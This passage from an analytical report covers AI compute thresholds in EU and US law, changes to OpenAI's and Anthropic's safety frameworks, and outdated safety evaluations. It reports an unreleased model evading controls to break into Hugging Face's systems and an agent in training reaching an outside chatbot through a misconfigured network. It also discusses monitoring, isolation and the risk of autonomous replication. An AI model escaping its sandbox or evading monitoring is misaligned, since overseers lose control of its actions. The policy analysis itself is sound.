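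Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute tracks danger. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. Models with lower loss are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. But each of these links is only approximate. Models have gotten worse at some tasks as they grew, other abilities have seemed to appear suddenly, and the harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

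### Counting to 10²⁵

A common approximation for the language models behind chatbots is:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

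Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. EU law would presume that this model poses a systemic risk, but California law wouldn't count it as a frontier model.

The total can also be calculated from the number of chips used and how long they run. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The example would therefore need almost 16,000 of these chips for 12 weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A developer would struggle to hide use on that scale from the data centre's owner.

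Sources differ on which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. The EU AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The European Commission's guidelines for developers (2025) include a separate annex on training compute. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

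### The US executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model they were training or planning to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to explain how they protected the model from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A small specialised model might be more useful than a large chatbot to someone designing a pathogen. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date, so officials could have changed both numbers without asking Congress.

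They had little time to do so, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation did not change how dangerous the models were. A requirement can also disappear before its reason does, which people who collect stories like the ashtray tend to forget. The thresholds in the three laws below apply only to general-purpose models, and none of the laws has a lower threshold for biological data.

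### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", but in practice the first test is the number of operations used in training. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Article 51*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

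The Act allows for the compute threshold being wrong in either direction. Providers must notify the authorities within two weeks of crossing it, but the law firm Pinsent Masons explains that they can argue that their model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

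The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends a detail of a law without new legislation and takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this "when necessary" and mentions better algorithms and hardware as possible reasons. It sets no date, and the Commission decides what is necessary.

The European Commission has so far been slow to decide whether to update the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 put a review of the threshold among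 the Commission's priorities for the year but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

The EU did amend other parts of the Act in 2026 through the "digital omnibus", a package that the European Parliament adopted in June. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mostly bought itself time. One part of the package concerns duplication, and under a text from the Council of the EU, the Commission could limit some of the Act's requirements for products that already have to meet equivalent ones under other EU laws. The Commission didn't need new legislation to revise the compute threshold,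 and it preferred to keep that revision separate from the omnibus. A regulator can leave a quick procedure unused for years, as the FAA did in the case of the "No Smoking" switch.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who develops one must publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. So a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train the largest model in the world and avoid the law's most demanding requirements.

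An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and, in response to opponents' concerns, removed the Attorney General's power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Only the Legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

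The law lists five things the department must take into account. Three are about convenience: whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The other two are similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of interested parties. The list doesn't include how well the threshold identifies dangerous models, although a general instruction to consider recent evidence would allow the department to consider this.

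The Legislature recorded the assumption behind its threshold. It wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that California may then need more legislation. Few of the requirements in the earlier sections came with a note about what would make them wrong.

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53. Governor Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text from the New York State Senate uses the same two numbers as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the revenue test replaced a definition of large developers based on computation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services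 can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. But the threshold is in the statute, and the office can only recommend changes to it in yearly reports, which begin in 2028.

| Law | Threshold in operations | Who can change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
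| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Under review; no commitment to a change as of April |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature | First recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Legislature | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

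### How the count and the capability come apart

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every h months, it falls to a tenth in about 3.3 × h months, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. The table shows this for an ability that took 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2023. The halving times are assumptions, and the real rate surely differs from one ability to another.

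| Halving time | Time to fall to a tenth | Operations needed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 12 months | 40 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 24 months | 80 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |

In all three rows, a model with that ability now falls below the Californian threshold, and in the first row it also falls below the EU's. Heim and Koessler expected the drift to be gradual, and none of the rows shows an overnight change. But if a legislature takes three years to revise a threshold, the threshold could still be off by a factor of eight or more.

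A quicker method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". The student gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the number in the earlier example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how regulators could monitor chips, warns that distillation may keep comparable models below the thresholds entirely. It lists distillation beside fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of pre-training.

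The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 covered any student of a frontier model whose computation cost more than $5 million. The final version has no such clause. Even the earlier version would not have covered the student above, because its training would have cost about $250,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ operations.

Developers can also make a model much more capable after pre-training with little computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model at the EU's threshold would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. One of these methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. If a developer uses a lot of compute for this, the Californian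 and New York counts will at least include it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, however, that the extra training can be extremely efficient. It adds that reinforcement learning requires computers to exchange fewer updates than pre-training does, which makes it easier to spread over many sites. This weakens another of the original arguments for using compute as a proxy, because a data centre's owner will find it harder to recognise a run that is spread over many centres.

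Training compute has become a less reliable proxy for a model's ability, mainly because developers and users can increase that ability after training. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 20 attempts. If a user lets it try 100 times and can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent, with no change to the model or its training compute. Models can also do better by producing long chains of reasoning before they answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that training uses only about one operation for every four used to run models, and expects the balance to shift further towards running them.

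This kind of ability costs the user money on every attempt. It also depends on recognising success, which is easier when breaking into a computer than when designing a pathogen. Distilled models may be the more worrying gap, because they are cheap to run as well as to train. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is now false at the frontier. That seems right, but a threshold only requires that models above it be more likely to be dangerous than models below it. *Beyond Training* itself describes an emerging view that thresholds remain useful for a first screening.

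### Too high or too low?

A threshold can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. The distilled student could be a dangerous model that a threshold misses, if its teacher was good at something dangerous. So could a small biology model of the kind the 2023 order singled out.

A fixed compute threshold covers more low-risk models as chips get cheaper. The price of computation for AI halved about every 2.1 years, according to figures that Heim and Koessler cite. If that trend continued, a training run that reached the EU's threshold for $7 million in 2024 would cost roughly $3 million now. A regional company could spend that much on a customer-service chatbot no more capable than models that have been public for years, and the EU would presume that it posed a systemic risk.

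Critics of both errors call the threshold outdated, but no single number can fix both because the errors need opposite remedies. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, it would exempt the company with the chatbot, but also an efficient developer whose dangerous model took 5 × 10²⁵. Lowering it would catch more dangerous models and many more chatbots.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on why it exists. If the worry is a particular ability, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, because the ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. If the worry is that nobody yet knows what the most advanced models can do, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train them. By Heim and Koessler's figures, training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, or tenfold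 every 20 months.

The review clauses are closer to the second reason. California's department must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", and the European Commission must keep its threshold in line with "the state of the art". Yet SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mainly by particular dangers, beginning with help in making weapons. A model that can give such help doesn't become safe because a competitor has trained a larger one. There can still be good grounds for raising the threshold, for instance if tests show that models of that size pose little risk, or if society has become better at stopping attacks. But somebody has to show that such grounds exist, and it isn't enough to show that those models have fallen behind the frontier.

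### A filter and what it lets through

The usual defence of compute thresholds is that they are only a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue that crossing one should lead regulators to look more closely, and that closer tests should then determine what the developer has to do. EU law already works this way for online platforms. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks, although reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view of compute thresholds and says they shouldn't feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

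This is a good answer to complaints about harmless models above the line, provided the first step places little burden on companies. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude measures with light duties, and stricter duties with higher thresholds. The EU and the US have done the reverse, since the EU has the lower threshold and the more extensive requirements. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* observed this difference in requirements between the AI Act and the 2023 US order. The company with the chatbot can try to rebut the presumption, but it has to do so before it is free of the duties.

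The defence is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them more closely. The Commission's power to designate such a model is therefore at least as important as the threshold itself. California and New York have no equivalent power. California's SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

A regulator could measure this error by testing the ten strongest models just below the threshold, along with a few small ones distilled from frontier models. It would use the same tests as for models above the threshold. If some of the models below it did as well on the dangerous tasks, the threshold would be missing models it was meant to catch. Complaints about drift would be premature if none came close. Like counting cigarette ends in lavatory ashtrays, this testing would take far less work than another three years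 of argument about the rule.

### Alternatives to the count

Capability tests are the most natural replacement for compute thresholds because they measure something closer to the danger. But they come too late to govern training, cost more, and have their own problems as models improve. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler think the tests should be used after the compute filter, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise treats the two as serving different purposes.

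Another option is to count "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If algorithms are now eight times as efficient as in 2023, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.6 × 10²⁶. This adjusts for better algorithms, but it requires agreement on the multiplier, and developers would have an incentive to argue for a small one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and experts. This approach is less tidy than a formula, but it could also take account of distillation.

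A study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, suggests measuring how many people use a model rather than its training compute. That makes sense for harms that grow with popularity, such as bad advice. It would be a poor guide to the risk from weapons, where one user may be enough, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

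Lawmakers could also attach duties to companies instead of models, an option discussed in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025). A company that has trained one frontier model would then have to assess everything it builds, including small distilled models and versions that only its own staff use. It couldn't avoid this duty by keeping each training run under the compute threshold. California and New York have moved partly in this direction with a revenue test, but it applies only to developers that also cross the compute threshold, and the required risk assessments cover only frontier models. Company duties would still miss a small developer that hasn't trained a frontier model but distils someone else's, so they would work best alongside a power to designate individual models.

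The hazard behind these laws remains, but training compute has become a less accurate proxy for it, much as a fairground ride's minimum height becomes wrong when the manufacturer redesigns the restraint. Repealing the thresholds would give regulators less warning of the largest training runs, where new dangerous abilities are still most likely to appear first. It makes more sense to keep the compute count as a trigger for notification and testing, and to give California and New York the power the EU already has to designate models. Whoever next changes the number should also record which danger it addresses, since that determines whether it should go up or down.

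## Risk categories and commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks

California needs a vote of its Legislature to change a compute threshold, but an AI company can rewrite its safety framework in a day without outside approval. A company may therefore drop a requirement too early as easily as too late. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, and Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause development in February 2026, though neither company argued that the danger had gone.

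### How a framework connects a danger to a safeguard

A frontier safety framework starts with a threat model. The company then decides how capable a model must be before the danger becomes serious, chooses tests that show whether a model is near that level, and states what it will do if a model reaches it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers, among other dangers, the risk that many more people could make a known biological weapon. A model crosses the threshold for this risk if it gives "novice" actors (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Automated tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. If a model scores above a level set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can decide that it has crossed the threshold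 or ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as laboratory studies. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

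Other companies use a similar design. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. The tests, the trigger and the safeguards all depend on the danger named at the start, so a company that removes a danger from its policy removes them too.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

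Persuasion was one of four dangers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI defined four levels by comparing a model's output with human persuasion:

| Level | What the model's content can match or do |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | A newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an average person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |

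OpenAI's framework also gave a reason for each level. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, and a model could remove almost all of that effort. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it scored high or below. The persuasion score alone could therefore, in principle, have stopped a release. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

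The 2025 version tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and pointed to its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It didn't discuss the other four criteria. The table applies all five to persuasion and to cybersecurity, which OpenAI kept. These judgments are debatable.

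| Criterion | Persuasion | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | Yes at the Critical level, doubtful below it | Yes, for example through attacks on industrial systems |
| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for harm | Weakly; a changed opinion is easier to measure than a changed election | Fairly well; a model either breaks into a test system or doesn't |
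| Severe: thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Disputed; a manipulated election may injure nobody | Yes |
| Net new: impossible with 2021 tools at that scale, by that actor or at that cost | Yes, because of the cost | Yes, because of the scale and cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Partly; people can correct a false belief but can rarely rerun an election | Yes, for the worst attacks |

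Persuasion meets the criteria less well than cybersecurity does, mainly on measurement and severity. But the definition of severe harm had barely changed. In 2023 OpenAI was already concerned only with risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and it counted persuasion among them. OpenAI changed its judgment of the hazard without reporting that models had become less persuasive or that society had become harder to manipulate.

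That judgment is reasonable for the lower levels, since a model that writes as well as a newspaper columnist is unlikely to kill thousands of people. It is much harder to accept for the Critical level, which OpenAI had described as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI could have deleted the lower levels and kept that one.

OpenAI could also have kept persuasion under study. The 2025 framework created "research categories" for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria, and OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, but not persuasion. The 2023 version included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion, and the new one still mentions both in its research categories. But those entries cover a model that tricks someone during a cyberattack or deceives the people overseeing it, not a government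 that uses a model to persuade its own voters.

### Where persuasion went

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion risks out of the framework, to be handled through the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It adds that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and mentions OpenAI's support for state laws on labelling AI-made content.

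These are real safeguards, but they limit what a model says and what customers do with it, whereas the old category could stop OpenAI from releasing the model at all. A release limit still works when a propagandist gets around the campaigning ban, so removing the category took away a backup.

Fortune (2025) reported that Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. It also reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was happy overall that it had updated the framework. The framework does keep some testing. If a model fell below the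 High threshold, its fine-tuned versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think their abilities have increased significantly.

Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. That seems a more serious weakness than the missing category, since it affects every danger the framework still covers.

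In May 2026, legal requirements in California and the European Union led OpenAI to cover persuasion again, 13 months after it decided that the subject didn't belong in its main framework. OpenAI wrote a separate document to meet those requirements and listed "harmful manipulation" among the risks the document covers.

### A category that OpenAI tightened

The same revision made the cybersecurity rule stricter. In 2023 a model reached Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 it had to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". (The explanation beside the new threshold still refers to exploits "for all software", apparently left over from the old one.)

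The change mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that Astra hadn't reached the threshold, since "many" systems wasn't "all" of them. Someone who checked the 2025 framework only for deletions would have missed the change.

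OpenAI also dropped the labels "low" and "medium" for every danger, because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. The company handled this removal well. No safeguard depended on the difference between the two labels, and readers could check the stated reason against the earlier version.

### Anthropic turns a trigger into a checkpoint

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the protections required at each. One danger the policy addressed was autonomous replication, meaning that a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help.

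In the first version, signs of this ability automatically triggered stricter protections. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, replaced the trigger with a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more testing and speed up work on stronger protections, but wouldn't automatically have to apply them. The policy kept an automatic trigger for models that could carry out AI research on their own.

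OpenAI made a similar change six months later, in 2025. It had tracked autonomous replication as part of "model autonomy", but moved it to the research categories because the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature".

In both cases the companies still believed the hazard existed but had lost confidence in the trigger. The ability to copy files and rent a server is a poor proxy for loss of control, which also depends on whether the model would try to escape and whether anyone could shut it down. A checkpoint is a fair response because it keeps the test and gives the company time to find out what the result means. The disadvantage is that someone must then decide what to do about the result, probably when colleagues are eager to release the model, whereas with an automatic trigger the company has made that decision in advance.

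### The commitment to pause

Under Anthropic's original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. This version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with external review. An appendix sets out commitments that relate to competitors.

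Anthropic's reasons were about other companies. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In an interview summarised by Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

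The commitment had two purposes, and these reasons undermine only one of them. Anthropic had hoped its example would lead other companies to accept similar limits, but by 2026 this had largely failed. The other purpose was to prevent Anthropic from building a model it couldn't make safe, and a competitor's behaviour doesn't make Anthropic's model safer.

Anthropic replies that a lone pause could make the world more dangerous. Suppose four companies each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent. If one company pauses and the others don't change, it falls to about 3.0 percent. The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises each remaining company's risk above about 1.33 percent, an increase of a third. An increase that large could happen if, for instance, the paused company's researchers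 and customers moved to careless rivals, or if governments stopped listening to the paused company.

A company that is safer than its rivals has a better case for continuing development instead of pausing. If the pausing company's risk were only 0.5 percent, a rise of about a sixth in the others' risk would cancel the benefit of the pause. However, Anthropic's commitment to pause applied only when it couldn't meet its own safety procedures, which is when its claim to be the safer company would be weakest.

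So the hazard remained, and Anthropic's stated reasons aren't mainly about faulty tests. Keeping the promise had become a greater disadvantage, because a pause would now mean falling behind more competitors who had promised nothing comparable. A regulator may properly consider such disadvantages too, but it would normally have to compare them with the rule's benefit. In its public argument, Anthropic says that the benefit of its promise may be negative, but doesn't estimate it.

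### Did Anthropic break its word?

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly instead of quietly ignoring the old text. Even so, the critics have a point. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing is expensive. If the company can cancel it for that reason, outsiders can't rely on it in the one situation it was for.

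The dispute grew in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement had over 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the Center's newsletter. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to pause, but they could agree that its conduct didn't match its warnings.

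OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading developer can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, which weakens the view that one company can't risk stopping alone. In August it paused training for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1. Anthropic's original commitment had no time limit, however, and pauses of days or weeks don't show that a company could survive a pause of a year.

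### OpenAI's rules after the July breach

OpenAI's pauses followed a failure of its safeguards. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an unreleased model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

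On August 18 OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. By then the company suspected that Astra would reach the Critical threshold. The 2025 version had promised another update before any model reached that threshold, but OpenAI had only begun the rewrite when the first model was about to reach it. The framework went out of date because the hazard grew, the opposite of what happened to the "No Smoking" switch.

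OpenAI responded by adding requirements. It now had to monitor all reinforcement learning on its more capable models with classifiers that check every token, which takes about 20 percent extra computation. So a company under commercial pressure doesn't always cut safeguards, even expensive ones. Like the FAA after the 1983 fires, OpenAI acted after an accident made the hazard hard to ignore.

In September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

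A safety case could help reviewers spot outdated requirements because it includes the rationale. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't reach the internet during training. Its evidence is that other models have tried to break out of the same environment and failed, and it assumes that those models are at least as capable as the one in training. If the developer later trains a model stronger than those, reviewers can see that the assumption is false and the test needs repeating. They couldn't see this from a rule that only required testing the environment once a year. But safety cases can become clutter too if staff copy the last one and change the model's name, much as miners filled in thousands of risk cards without identifying hazards.

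OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model can move to the next stage only after it and its safeguards pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI uses different safeguards at different stages and explains why. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Research models haven't finished their safety training, they sometimes work in very large groups (OpenAI once put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem), and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks. Staff who later want to relax the isolation can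 check whether each of these reasons still applies.

An incident on September 20 showed why OpenAI uses several layers. An agent in training found a badly configured part of the network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It has since added two independent barriers and a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Monitoring caught a failure of isolation, so neither had made the other redundant.

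According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies are still within the organisation, and the people who set the standard of evidence can also lower it.

### The style rules in the Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec. Earlier sections had asked for a warm, helpful tone and given default advice on formatting, such as when to use bullet points. The revised document is organised around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

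Most of the style guidance wasn't there for safety. The problem it addressed has probably shrunk as models have improved, just as an experienced employee doesn't need the business letter template that a new one may need. If OpenAI is wrong about this, the likely result is some badly formatted answers, which it would notice quickly.

The same argument would be riskier for a rule against manipulating people. A model that understands an audience well enough to write without a style guide may also be better at changing the audience's mind. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, it cited the Model Spec's ban on using its products to manipulate political views as one of the remaining safeguards. Anyone who edits the Model Spec therefore needs to know that it now covers part of a risk that OpenAI no longer tracks. Otherwise, OpenAI could remove both safeguards in two sensible-looking revisions,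 each made on the assumption that the other document covers the danger.

### What a regulator must explain and a company need not

A US regulator that deletes a safety rule has to invite and answer comments, and may also have to defend its reasons in court. In 1981 NHTSA rescinded a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers had planned to fit mostly detachable automatic belts, and the agency doubted that these would do much good. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the decision because NHTSA hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. An agency must give a reasoned analysis when it removes a rule, just as it must when it makes one.

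OpenAI would have had trouble justifying its removal of persuasion under that test. It didn't explain in its framework why it rejected the obvious alternatives of keeping only the Critical level or making persuasion a research category. Anthropic gave a fuller explanation for dropping the pause, but it didn't have to answer anyone's objections before the change took effect.

Companies publish some of what a reader needs to follow changes to their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists its main changes. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and offers marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for 3.0, the version that dropped the pause, perhaps because so much had changed that a comparison would have been unreadable.

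California's SB 53 now requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the company to invite comments or consider alternatives. A company may keep the framework required by law separate from its voluntary one, as OpenAI does. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and those practices may be the easiest to drop without a public explanation.

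Giving companies the FAA's procedures in full would be a mistake. The FAA took 32 years to make a useless switch optional, while OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks of a breach. A company needs that speed when it adds a safeguard, but rarely when it removes one. It could let additions take effect immediately and publish deletions 30 days in advance, stating whether the hazard has gone, the test has failed or the safeguard has become too burdensome. An urgent deletion, such as removing a safeguard that turns out to be dangerous, could skip the wait.

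Safety rules tend to stay in place once adopted, which is why a mine keeps using a pointless form. This tendency protects an AI company's commitment to pause training much less, because a pause would reduce the company's revenue and hurt the executives who can abolish the commitment.

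## AI safety evaluations whose assumptions no longer hold

Under their safety frameworks, AI companies use tests to decide when a model needs more safeguards, and these tests can go out of date faster than the frameworks. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by thezvi. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but some of the tests that companies use to make decisions about safeguards have gone out of date almost as quickly.

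Some safety tests stop working while their results still look reassuring, because judging risk from a score depends on assumptions that nobody checks when running the test. This problem is harder to spot than a test on which every model gets top marks.

### From a failed task to a safe model

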